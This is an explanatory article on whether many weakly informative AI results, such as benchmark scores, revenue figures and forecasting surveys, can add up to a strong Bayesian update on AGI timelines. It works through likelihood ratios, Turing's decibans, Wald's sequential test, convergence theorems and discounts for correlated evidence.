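# Can many weak AI results add up to a strong update on AGI timelines?

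## What makes an AI result weak evidence about timelines?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of artificial intelligence arrives. People ask most often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the mental work of human professionals in every field. Forecast dates vary partly because definitions of AGI do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The report surveyed AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that such a system exists,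 assuming this happens before 2100 at all. Other forecasters give dates in the early 2030s.

People revise their timelines in response to news such as a new model, a company's revenue, or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule). Most single items should move a timeline very little. How much one should move it depends more on what people expected beforehand than on how good the result is.

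The example question throughout is whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2035. The short hypothesis is that it will, and the long hypothesis is that it will arrive later or never. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% credence in the short hypothesis, where a credence is the probability a person gives to a claim at a given time. The 50% and the likelihood ratios in the worked examples are illustrative.

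### Bayes' rule in odds form

A laboratory announces a result, E. The forecaster asks how probable E was if the short hypothesis is true, and how probable if the long one is. Say she answers 60% and 50%. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, here 1.2. Bayes' rule then gives her new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(E | short) / P(E | long)

Odds are the credence divided by one minus the credence, so a credence of 50% means odds of 1. Multiplying by 1.2 gives odds of 1.2, which convert back to a credence of 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%. The same multiplication would raise a credence of 10% to just under 12%, and one of 90% to about 91.5%.

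A result is more diagnostic the further its likelihood ratio is from 1. A ratio of 1.2 is only slightly diagnostic, while ratios of 20 and 1/20 are both highly diagnostic, with 1/20 favouring the long hypothesis. The weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is zero for a ratio of 1, about 0.18 for 1.2 and about 3 for 20. Combining results multiplies their ratios and so adds their weights, which means that many small weights can in principle add up to a large one.

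The rule has no term for how impressive E is. If E had a 95% chance under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the forecaster stays at 50%. The same is true if E had a 5% chance under both. People find this case harder to accept because E is surprising, yet it gives no reason to change the forecast.

A surprising result is weak evidence about timelines if it is about as unlikely under short timelines as under long ones. AI revenue in 2025 came close to being such a case. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the coming year between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Half of the respondents expected machines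 that beat human workers at every task by 2030, so even a group with very short timelines underestimated revenue. The miss supports short timelines only to the extent that people with long timelines would have found $30 billion even less likely. That is hard to judge, and it can't be inferred from the size of the miss alone.

### Progress that both camps expected

Arguments about timelines often cite two measures of general progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human for the model to still complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, a model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds at about 80% of the software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks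 into one number. Only the differences between ECI scores are meaningful, and they can be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

Both measures have risen fast, but a new high supports the short hypothesis only if it was more likely under that hypothesis than under the long one.

In July 2025, people from two opposed camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly overtakes humans. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the two sides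 share. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed it gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI. Yet all of them thought that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate within a few years, meaning that AI would match or beat human experts on them. They thought it possible that this would happen by 2027 or 2028 for every capability benchmark in the technical reports of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

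Kapoor and Narayanan can expect high benchmark scores without shortening their timelines because they think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that a high score does not show that a system can do the job the benchmark imitates. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and job performance but treats it as smaller. Clumsy failures also do little to show which side is right, since neither side would be very surprised if AI systems at the end of 2029 still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.

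Two camps can agree that a result is possible but disagree about how probable it is. To use made-up numbers, one camp might have given saturation by 2028 a 90% chance and the other 75%. Saturation would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and take the forecaster from 50% to 55%. A failure to saturate would have a ratio of 0.10 / 0.25, or 0.4, and take her down to 29%. Expected progress is therefore weak evidence, and its absence would be considerably stronger evidence.

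The Forecasting Research Institute survey shows the same pattern as the workshop. The expert panel that put AGI at 2050 also gave even odds that by 2030 a model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The superforecasters said 2028 for those tasks and 2047 for AGI. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that a model could complete with 80% success took a human expert 1.5 hours, and both groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were about three and a half hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than double the previous record. The experts had already forecast about that much progress for the year while putting AGI at 2050, so any weight the result has for them must come mostly from its arriving more than seven months early.

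People's AGI timelines correlate somewhat with their benchmark forecasts. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 gave higher forecasts for several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At the end of the year, respondents with longer timelines had been slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a year of benchmark scores barely distinguished the two groups. The comparison is narrow, because nine in ten respondents expected human-level AI by 2040. Few held the multi-decade timelines that Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, has defended in public.

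The likelihood ratio of a result also depends on what a person already believes. Each hypothesis covers several more specific stories, and how probable a result is under the hypothesis depends on how much credence the person gives to each story. Suppose the doubling time of METR's time horizon falls from seven months to four. Take three possible trends, one that stays at seven months, one that runs at four, and one that keeps getting steeper, and let the chance of AGI by 2035 be 20%, 50% and 90% under them. A sceptic who gives the three trends 70%, 25% and 5% starts with a credence of 31% in the short hypothesis. An enthusiast who gives them 10%, 30% and 60% starts at 71%. If both become certain that the four-month trend is the true one, both move to 50%, so the same news raises the sceptic's credence by 19 points and lowers the enthusiast's by 21. These numbers are invented too, and a real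 measurement would leave both less than certain, so their credences would move only part of the way.

### How weak is weak?

Hardly anybody has measured how much evidence a single AI event provides about timelines. In the closest study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked which events would most change forecasts of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The study addressed timelines only indirectly, so its figures are only a guide to orders of magnitude.

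Starting in 2022, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that person's estimate, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions. They turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. After a quick filtering round, eight sceptical superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, and 11 experts worried about AI answered random subsets. The eight superforecasters knew the opposing case well because they had taken part in the project behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which paired sceptics with worried experts.

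For each event c, a respondent gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of extinction, U, if it did. Together with the respondent's starting estimate, these fix the "value of information":

VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U | not c), P(U)]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Dividing VOI by the value of an event that would settle U gives the percentage of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

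| Event | Sceptical superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not help, by 2050 | 6.34% | no data |
| AI systems keep many people from money, voting or free movement, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| An AI passes a well-known Turing test bet before 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
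| Machine intelligence reaches parity with humans before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI autonomously buys over $1 million of goods or services a year, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

On this scale, an event with the illustrative ratio of 1.2, such as a 60% chance under the short hypothesis and a 50% chance under the long one, would remove about 0.7% of the uncertainty of a forecaster who starts at 50%. The experts' average was 0.63% for questions resolving in 2030 and 5.9% for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, so they expected to learn far more from the distant events. The superforecasters showed no such difference.

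A question's popularity was a poor guide to how informative it was. The researchers also had the superforecasters rate some of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Some gap was to be expected, since the interviews were designed to find informative questions and the platforms were not, but a factor of nine is still large.

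The ranking within the table isn't very reliable. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant, and a single superforecaster produced most of the 3.55%. He thought the event only 0.5% likely but would have raised his extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The starting estimates were also unstable. Between July 2023 and a follow-up early the next year, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled theirs, a bigger change than the group had predicted on average for any event except the top two in the table. McCaslin and colleagues also report a "relative risk", the new probability divided by the old, which is easy to mistake for a likelihood ratio. If an expert goes from 17% to 32%, the relative risk is 1.9, but the likelihood ratio is 2.3, the factor by which his odds rose.

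### Ratios of 1, ratios near 1 and ratios nobody knows

People use "weak evidence" for three quite different situations.

Some results are equally probable whether AGI timelines are short or long. Their likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so they have zero weight as evidence, and so do a thousand of them combined. Two of the platform questions, one about language models playing chess and one about AI-made films, scored 0.00% with the superforecasters, which is about as close to zero weight as real data comes.

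A likelihood ratio slightly off 1, such as 1.2, still moves a forecaster's probability by a few percentage points. She is wrong to ignore it, particularly if more results like it are coming.

Sometimes nobody can say what a result's likelihood ratio is. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that you can't form a likelihood ratio without knowing each hypothesis well enough to reason from inside it, just as a detective can't weigh a clue against a suspect without some idea of how the suspect could have done it. This is especially hard with "AGI arrives later or never", because that hypothesis covers very different worlds. AGI might come late because chip supply stalls, because governments step in, or because benchmarks never measured the right thing. A run of record scores is improbable if chip supply stalls, but quite ordinary if the benchmarks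 measured the wrong thing. A forecaster has to decide how much credence to give each world before she can estimate how probable the scores are if AGI arrives later or never, which is the denominator of the ratio.

Averaging over the possible worlds always gives a likelihood ratio, but two careful people can get quite different numbers. Outsiders are also bad at guessing which events others will find informative. McCaslin and colleagues asked five collaborators who had worked closely with the worried experts to predict which questions those experts would value. For the 2030 questions, the predictions correlated negatively with the experts' ratings. The experts rated the question about autonomous purchasing second highest, though the researchers had drawn it at random from the bottom half of the list.

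A forecaster who leaves her credence unchanged in such a case is in effect claiming that the likelihood ratio is 1, which nobody has shown. It seems better to write down a range for the ratio. If it could be anything from 0.8 to 1.5, a forecaster who started at 50% should say that her credence belongs between 44% and 60%, but that she doesn't know where.

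## Can many weak results add up to near-certainty?

Many weak results can add up to near-certainty if two conditions hold. The forecaster has to know how probable each result was under each hypothesis, and the results have to be conditionally independent. Two results are conditionally independent if, for someone who already knows which hypothesis is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Real AI results satisfy neither condition very well, but the ideal case shows how strong the combined evidence from weak results can be.

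Under these conditions the forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of all her results or, which comes to the same thing, add up their weights:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Each w is the weight of one result. The logarithm of the odds is 0 at a credence of 50% and about 2.94 at 95%, where the odds are 19. So the forecaster needs a total weight of about 2.94 to move from 50% to 95%. That total can come from one strong result or from several hundred weak ones.

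How much evidence a forecaster needs depends on her starting probability. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a box that always beeps for the winning lottery combination and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time, so each beep has a likelihood ratio of 4. If ten independent boxes all beep, the combined ratio is about a million. But the lottery has 131 million combinations, so well over a hundred losing ones would be expected to pass the same test. A forecaster who starts at 50% would reach 94% after two beeps.

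### Seventeen results or 146

Suppose each result is either "high" or "low", such as a benchmark score above or below a level the forecaster chose in advance. A high result has a probability of 0.6 under the short hypothesis and 0.5 under the long one, which gives a ratio of 1.2 and a weight of 0.182. A low result has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, which gives a ratio of 0.8 and a weight of −0.223.

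If every result is high, her probability reaches 94.9% after 16 results and 95.7% after 17, which takes about four months at one result a week. But a run of 17 high results is very improbable even if AGI is coming by 2035, because 0.6^17 is about one in 5,900. A forecaster who saw such a run would have good reason to doubt her 0.6 or to ask whether anybody was publishing the low results.

If the short hypothesis is true, about four results in ten come out low and count against it. The average weight of a result is then

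0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 ≈ 0.020

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions. In general, if a result has several possible outcomes, and outcome i has probability pᵢ under the short hypothesis and qᵢ under the long one, the divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is the average weight that one result adds in favour of the short hypothesis if that hypothesis is true. If the long hypothesis is true, p and q swap places, and the average in this example is again about 0.020, but in favour of the long hypothesis.

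High and low results nearly cancel, so the average gain per result is only a ninth of what a high result contributes. At that average of 0.0201, it takes 146 results to reach 2.94. At one result a week, that is nearly three years, compared with four months for the unbroken run of high results.

Even after 146 results, there is roughly a one in nine chance that the total weight is below zero and favors the wrong hypothesis. The weight of a single result has a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of results, so after 146 results the total has a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. The forecaster's final probability is also very sensitive to the number of high results. She ends at 96% if 88 of the 146 are high, but at 46% if 80 are, although 80 is still a majority. A low result weighs slightly more than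 a high one, so the total is positive only if more than 55% of the results are high.

Disappointing results are routine in the example, though people who follow AI news often treat one as something that a person with short timelines has to explain away. *Update Yourself Incrementally*, a post by Yudkowsky reprinted on the site Read the Sequences, argues informally that a correct theory that predicts only probabilities will sometimes run into contrary evidence, and that the right response is to lower one's credence a little and wait. If the theory is true, supporting evidence will outweigh contrary evidence on average, and the credence will rise again. The arithmetic supports this, but the recovery can take a long time.

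Each weight should also be added only once. In *One Argument Against An Army*, from the same series, citizens of an invented country blame their neighbour for a series of meteor strikes, based on three facts. They answer every new objection by repeating these facts, and they grow more confident each time. The three facts were already in the total, so only the objection added new weight, and it should have made them less confident.

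### How the number grows as results get weaker

The table holds the probability of a high result at 0.5 under the long hypothesis and varies it under the short one. The last column gives the number of results needed for the average total to reach 2.94 if the short hypothesis is true.

| Chance of a high result under the short hypothesis | Ratio of a high result | Results needed if all are high | Results needed if they come out mixed |
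|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 7 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 17 | 146 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 31 | 588 |
| 0.51 | 1.02 | 149 | about 14,700 |
| 0.50 | 1 | never | never |

Halving the gap between the two probabilities, from 0.10 to 0.05, roughly doubles the number in the third column but quadruples the number in the fourth. The fourth grows faster because each high result has about half the weight and the high and low results also cancel more completely. For small gaps, the number of mixed results needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the gap. At one result a day, the 14,700 in the fourth row would take forty years to collect, so the question about 2035 would be settled long before then.

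Every weight in the last row is zero, so adding more results doesn't change the total. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* gives the general rule that the expected weight in favour of a true hypothesis is positive unless the experiment is irrelevant to that hypothesis, in which case it is zero. So if a forecaster thinks a kind of AI news is equally likely under short and long timelines, collecting more of it gives her no evidence about which is right. If she thinks the likelihood ratio is 1.02, many such results could in principle add up to strong evidence, but she would have to be sure that the ratio is 1.02 and not 1, and hardly anybody can judge a probability to within one percentage point.

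### Turing's decibans

Alan Turing added up weak evidence in this way to break ciphers during the Second World War. *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015) is a typeset edition of his declassified paper. He called the likelihood ratio a "factor" and measured its logarithm in bans. One ban corresponds to a ratio of 10, and a deciban (a tenth of a ban) corresponds to a ratio of about 1.26.

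In Turing's worked example, a man has died, and the starting odds that the cause was heart failure are 1 to 4. The man died in his bed, which Turing supposes is true of two-thirds of men who die of heart failure and a quarter of other men, so the ratio is 8/3, or 4.3 decibans. The man's father died of heart failure, which adds 3.8 decibans, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which adds 10. Subtracting 6 for the starting odds from the total of 18.1 leaves 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 that the cause was heart failure. Turing admitted that his facts were probably "hopelessly inaccurate", but he stated the assumption that they are independent of each other, both among men who die of heart failure and among men who die of something else.

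Turing wrote that such products can run to thousands of factors in cryptography. When he scored the letters in one column of an enciphered message, he treated each letter as independent of the others, which he noted was not quite correct but was a useful approximation. He could accept this approximation because he understood how the cipher worked and had counted letter frequencies in English text, so he knew his likelihoods far better than anybody knows the probability of a benchmark score under short timelines.

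I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, later described the work in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979). He thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive. A high result in the running example is worth 0.8 decibans, so a person could just about perceive it. The average gain per result is less than a tenth of a deciban. If Good was right, nobody can track gains that small by intuition, so a forecaster who wants to use them has to keep a written score.

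Turing also worked out how unreliable such totals are. When the evidence comes in many small independent pieces, the total weight roughly follows a normal distribution with a variance about twice its mean (in natural logarithms). Any large set of weak, independent results with an expected total of 2.94 therefore has about the same one-in-nine chance of pointing the wrong way as the example, even if the numbers behind it aren't 0.6 and 0.5. Good recalled that the variance was "disconcertingly large" in the wartime work, as it later was in radar.

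Another of Turing's theorems says that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1. In the example, if the long hypothesis is true, half the results have a ratio of 1.2 and half have 0.8. If the results are independent, the product of their ratios also averages 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 19 or more at most one time in 19, and 19 is the ratio needed to move from 50% to 95%. So if AGI will not arrive by 2035, a forecaster who starts at 50% and has the right likelihoods has at most about a 5% chance of being at 95% or more after any given number of results.

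### When to stop counting

Good also credits Turing with the idea of adding weights until the total crosses either an upper threshold, where one accepts the hypothesis, or a lower threshold, where one rejects it. Turing did not develop the mathematics, but the statistician Abraham Wald did so independently and published it as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). In Wald's test, the investigator first chooses an acceptable risk for each kind of error, and those risks determine the thresholds. If she accepts 5% for both, the thresholds are approximately +2.94 and −2.94. With these thresholds, a forecaster who starts at 50% would follow the news until her credence reached either 95% or 5%.

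*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculated how much the method saves compared with fixing the number of observations beforehand. The calculation is for Brownian motion, the continuous curve that a sum of many tiny independent steps resembles. When the two kinds of error have equal risks, the average saving is always between 36% and 75%, and it is 51% when both risks are 5%.

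In the running example, their formulas give about 269 results for a fixed-length test and about 132 for Wald's. The fixed-length test needs more than 146 because 146 results still have an 11% chance of pointing the wrong way, and reducing that to 5% takes about 120 more. Wald's test needs fewer on average because the forecaster can stop when a run is lopsided early, and only the ambiguous runs go on for hundreds of results.

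The proof of optimality assumes that one of the two hypotheses is exactly right. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the optimality does not carry over to values other than the two under test. Suppose the true chance of a high result is 0.55, halfway between the forecaster's figures. Her weights then cancel almost exactly, so the total has almost no tendency to rise or fall. It will still reach one of the thresholds, after roughly 210 results on average, and is about equally likely to reach either. She would then be 95% confident of one of two hypotheses that are equally far from the truth. Turing saw this danger in his own examples and warned that one must always allow for theories that nobody has yet suggested.

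### What happens in the very long run

Mathematicians have also proved that, with enough data, a person who follows Bayes' rule arrives at the truth. The best-known result is a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. The theorem has three conditions. Given the true hypothesis, the data must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Different hypotheses must imply different distributions of data, which excludes the case where every ratio is 1. Finally, the person must have taken the true hypothesis seriously at the start, because the theorem guarantees convergence only when the truth lies within a set of hypotheses to which she initially gave a total probability of 1.

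Critics have objected that the third condition makes the guarantee rather hollow. Someone who puts all her credence on one hypothesis satisfies the theorem but will stay wrong forever if that hypothesis is false. Miller accepts this but replies that a sensible spread of initial credence makes the guarantee very broad. With two hypotheses, the problem doesn't arise if both start with credence above zero. The theorem is less useful for an unlimited family of possible AI growth curves, because the set of curves on which convergence may fail can be very large even if the initial credences look reasonable.

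In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about two people who disagree but see the same endless stream of data and update correctly. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains the condition under which their forecasts converge, called absolute continuity. Every event that the first person considers impossible must also be impossible according to the second. Then, with probability 1 according to the second person, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any future event shrinks to zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that this condition is essentially necessary. In the example, a person who is certain of the short hypothesis and one who is certain of the long hypothesis don't meet it, and no run of high and low results would bring them together.

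Two forecasters who start at 10% and 90% do meet it. If the short hypothesis is true, the enthusiast, who starts at 90%, reaches 95% after about 37 mixed results, and the sceptic, who starts at 10%, gets there after about 255, again counting by the average total. By then the enthusiast is above 99.9%, so the gap between them has shrunk from 80 percentage points to 5. They agree for practical purposes only because both are now close to 100%. The ratio between their odds has not changed, because both multiplied their odds by the same numbers.

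Neither theorem specifies how long convergence takes, which matters because the question about 2035 has a deadline. Sceptics and enthusiasts will agree on the answer in January 2036 whatever they do before then. Whether they can get close to it sooner depends on the average weight per result and the number of independent results.

Weak results can therefore add up to near-certainty, but it takes many of them, and the conclusion depends heavily on the forecaster's two conditions. Suppose high results in fact come up 60% of the time under both hypotheses, because laboratories always publish flattering scores, but she still believes that they come up only 50% of the time under the long hypothesis. Her credence would climb towards 95% exactly as it does in the example, even though she would have learned nothing about AGI. She could just as easily be wrong about independence. Satvik Beri, a data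 scientist quoted in *Strong evidence is common*, blames much overconfidence on people who add up many small pieces of information and pay too little attention to the correlations between them. This mistake is easy to make with AI news, because a laboratory that releases one strong model may announce a dozen record scores on the same afternoon.

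## Why can the likelihood ratios of correlated results not be multiplied?

A forecaster who has seen the first three record scores from a new model can largely predict the next nine, so she learns little from them. If she multiplied all twelve likelihood ratios, she would ignore this. The correct way to combine two results comes from the chain rule of probability, under which the probability of the second result has to take account of the first:

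P(E₁ and E₂ | short) = P(E₁ | short) × P(E₂ | short, E₁)

The same rule holds under the long hypothesis, and dividing one by the other gives

combined ratio = [P(E₁ | short) / P(E₁ | long)] × [P(E₂ | short, E₁) / P(E₂ | long, E₁)]

The first bracket is the ordinary likelihood ratio of E₁. The second is the likelihood ratio of E₂ for someone who already knows E₁, which can be very different from the ratio of E₂ alone. If the results are conditionally independent, these two ratios for E₂ are equal, and the forecaster can multiply the separate ratios of E₁ and E₂. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) note in *Phantom Evidence* that the independence has to hold under both hypotheses.

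The extreme case is a single result reported twice. A laboratory announces a score with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the next morning a newspaper reports the announcement. Given the announcement, the newspaper story was almost certain whether AGI is near or far, so its ratio is about 1 and the forecaster stays at 55%. If she counted the story as a second result, she would go to 59%. If ten newspapers ran the story and she counted them all, she would go to 88%.

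Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, work through a milder case. Two friends, Alex and Jessie, each predict a storm tomorrow. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and each friend sometimes misreports the forecast they heard. Alex's prediction raises a listener's probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. Jessie's then raises it to 82% if the two friends heard different forecasts, but only to 76% if they heard the same one. Jessie's report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. It still helps in the second case because it is evidence that Alex repeated the forecast correctly. But no number of friends who heard that one forecast could raise the probability above 80%, because they can only establish what the forecast was.

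Sources can also depend on each other because they talked or have similar backgrounds, like two doctors with the same training. Pilditch and colleagues point out that these kinds of dependence can all produce the same pattern of agreement, even though they affect the strength of the evidence differently. A forecaster who sees only that several results agree therefore can't tell how much to discount them.

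### When every pair of results is equally correlated

The size of the discount is easy to derive in one idealised case. Suppose each result is a number x, such as a benchmark score, that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under both hypotheses. Its mean is higher by δ under the short hypothesis, and m is the midpoint between the two means. The weight of a single result is then

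w = δ(x − m) / σ²

Now take n such results, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them once the hypothesis is fixed. Since the results are interchangeable, their average contains everything they reveal about the hypothesis. The average is itself normal, so the same formula gives its weight, with the variance of the average in place of σ². That variance comes from n separate variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by n²:

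variance of the average = σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With independent results it would be σ²/n, so correlation makes it larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The weight shrinks by the same factor:

correct total weight = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The effective number of results is how many independent results would carry the same information:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Kamitani and Shirakawa derive the same expression and show that the expected weight of evidence is proportional to it. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

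Ten results with a ratio of 1.3 each multiply to about 14 to 1, which would move the forecaster from 50% to 93%. If ρ is 0.7, she has to divide the total weight of 2.62 by 7.3, which leaves 0.36. That is a ratio of about 1.4 to 1 and gives her a credence of 59%, compared with 57% after the first result alone.

| Correlation given the hypothesis | Effective number of 10 results | Effective number of 100 results | Ceiling |
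|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A small correlation slightly reduces the combined weight of ten results but greatly reduces that of a hundred, which makes it hard to reach near-certainty from very weak results. Normal results with δ equal to a fifth of σ are about as weak as the high and low results of the running example, and it takes 147 independent ones to reach 95% on average. If ρ is only 0.1, those 147 results carry as much weight as 9.4 independent ones. Their average total is then 0.19, about the weight of one result with a ratio of 1.2, so nearly three years of weekly news would typically leave the forecaster at 55%.

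Waiting for more news doesn't necessarily help. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which is about people comparing AI outputs, turns the formula round to give the number of correlated judgments that match n₀ independent ones:

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

For n₀ = 147, the forecaster needs 172 results if ρ is 0.001 and about 550 if it is 0.005. Once ρ reaches 1/147, or about 0.007, no number of results is enough, and hardly anyone could tell a correlation that small from zero by following the news.

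A forecaster who multiplies the likelihood ratios of correlated results will often be confidently wrong. Suppose the long hypothesis is true and she treats the 147 results as independent. If they are independent, she has less than a 1% chance of assigning 95% or more to the short hypothesis. If ρ is 0.1, the chance is about 27%, because the results tend to err together and can move her total much further in either direction. If the short hypothesis were true, she would be about as likely to become wrongly confident in the long one. A cluster of disappointing results therefore needs the same discount as a cluster of record-setting results.

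The ceiling of 1/ρ depends on every pair of results being equally correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI models used as judges, cautions that it is not a general bound for other patterns of correlation. Suppose results come in groups, with perfect correlation inside each group and none between groups. The effective number of results is then the number of groups, so it grows with each new group. A forecaster would gain nothing from a thirteenth score in an old group, but the first score in a new group would count as one full result.

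### An error that every result shares

The ceiling is easier to understand if each result is a sum of three parts: the level that the forecaster wants to learn, an error common to all the results, and an error of its own. The common error has variance ρσ² and each separate error has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The variance of the average is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

The separate errors average out as n grows, but the first term does not depend on n. Suppose all the scores in a set are too high because the model's training data contained the test questions. A thousand such scores would determine the sum of the true level and the common error almost exactly, but the forecaster still couldn't separate the two. She would need a result from outside the set, such as a score on unpublished questions.

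In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler (1985) studied decision-makers who consult several experts or models. They treated each source as giving an estimate with some error, and paid special attention to errors that follow a joint normal distribution. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". The value of each additional source can fall quickly, and even in the limit of very many sources, their total value can be well below the value of knowing the truth.

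Another correlated expert adds "usually very little", according to *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991). *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found much the same pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging the predictions of more participants brought sharply diminishing gains, which the average dependence between their errors helps to explain.

We can measure how far naive multiplication goes wrong with AI systems that grade other systems' answers, because the right answers are available. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula the nine models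 were worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. A second method, which doesn't assume equal correlations, gave 2.16 votes for the nine models.

If the nine models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, barely better than the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. Kohli allowed for some items being harder than others, but this explained only 7% of the shortfall with three levels of difficulty and 13.5% with ten. The models were judging sentences, so we can't apply the figure of 0.39 to news about AGI. But the study shows that multiplying the likelihood ratios of unanimous results can be badly misleading, even when the results come from seven different companies.

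### Correlated overall, independent given the hypothesis

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between results that remains once the hypothesis is fixed. It is easy to confuse with the overall correlation, which can be high even when no discount is needed.

Suppose two results are conditionally independent, and each has a 90% chance under the short hypothesis and a 10% chance under the long one. A forecaster who starts at 50% on the short hypothesis gives each result a 50% chance. The overall correlation between them is 0.64, and once the first has happened, the chance of the second rises to 82%. She is still right to multiply the likelihood ratios, because the first result makes the second more likely only by making the short hypothesis more likely. Each ratio is 9, so together they give 81 to 1. If she put 0.64 into the formula for the effective number, she would get about 15 to 1 and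 understate the evidence.

Any two results that bear on the same question are correlated overall because both depend on the answer, so a correlation doesn't by itself prove double counting. But weak results get very little correlation from this source. If two results are conditionally independent, and each has a 60% chance under one hypothesis and a 50% chance under the other, their overall correlation is only about 0.01. If a forecaster thinks that two such results have an overall correlation of 0.5, nearly all of it must remain after she fixes the hypothesis, and she has to discount for it.

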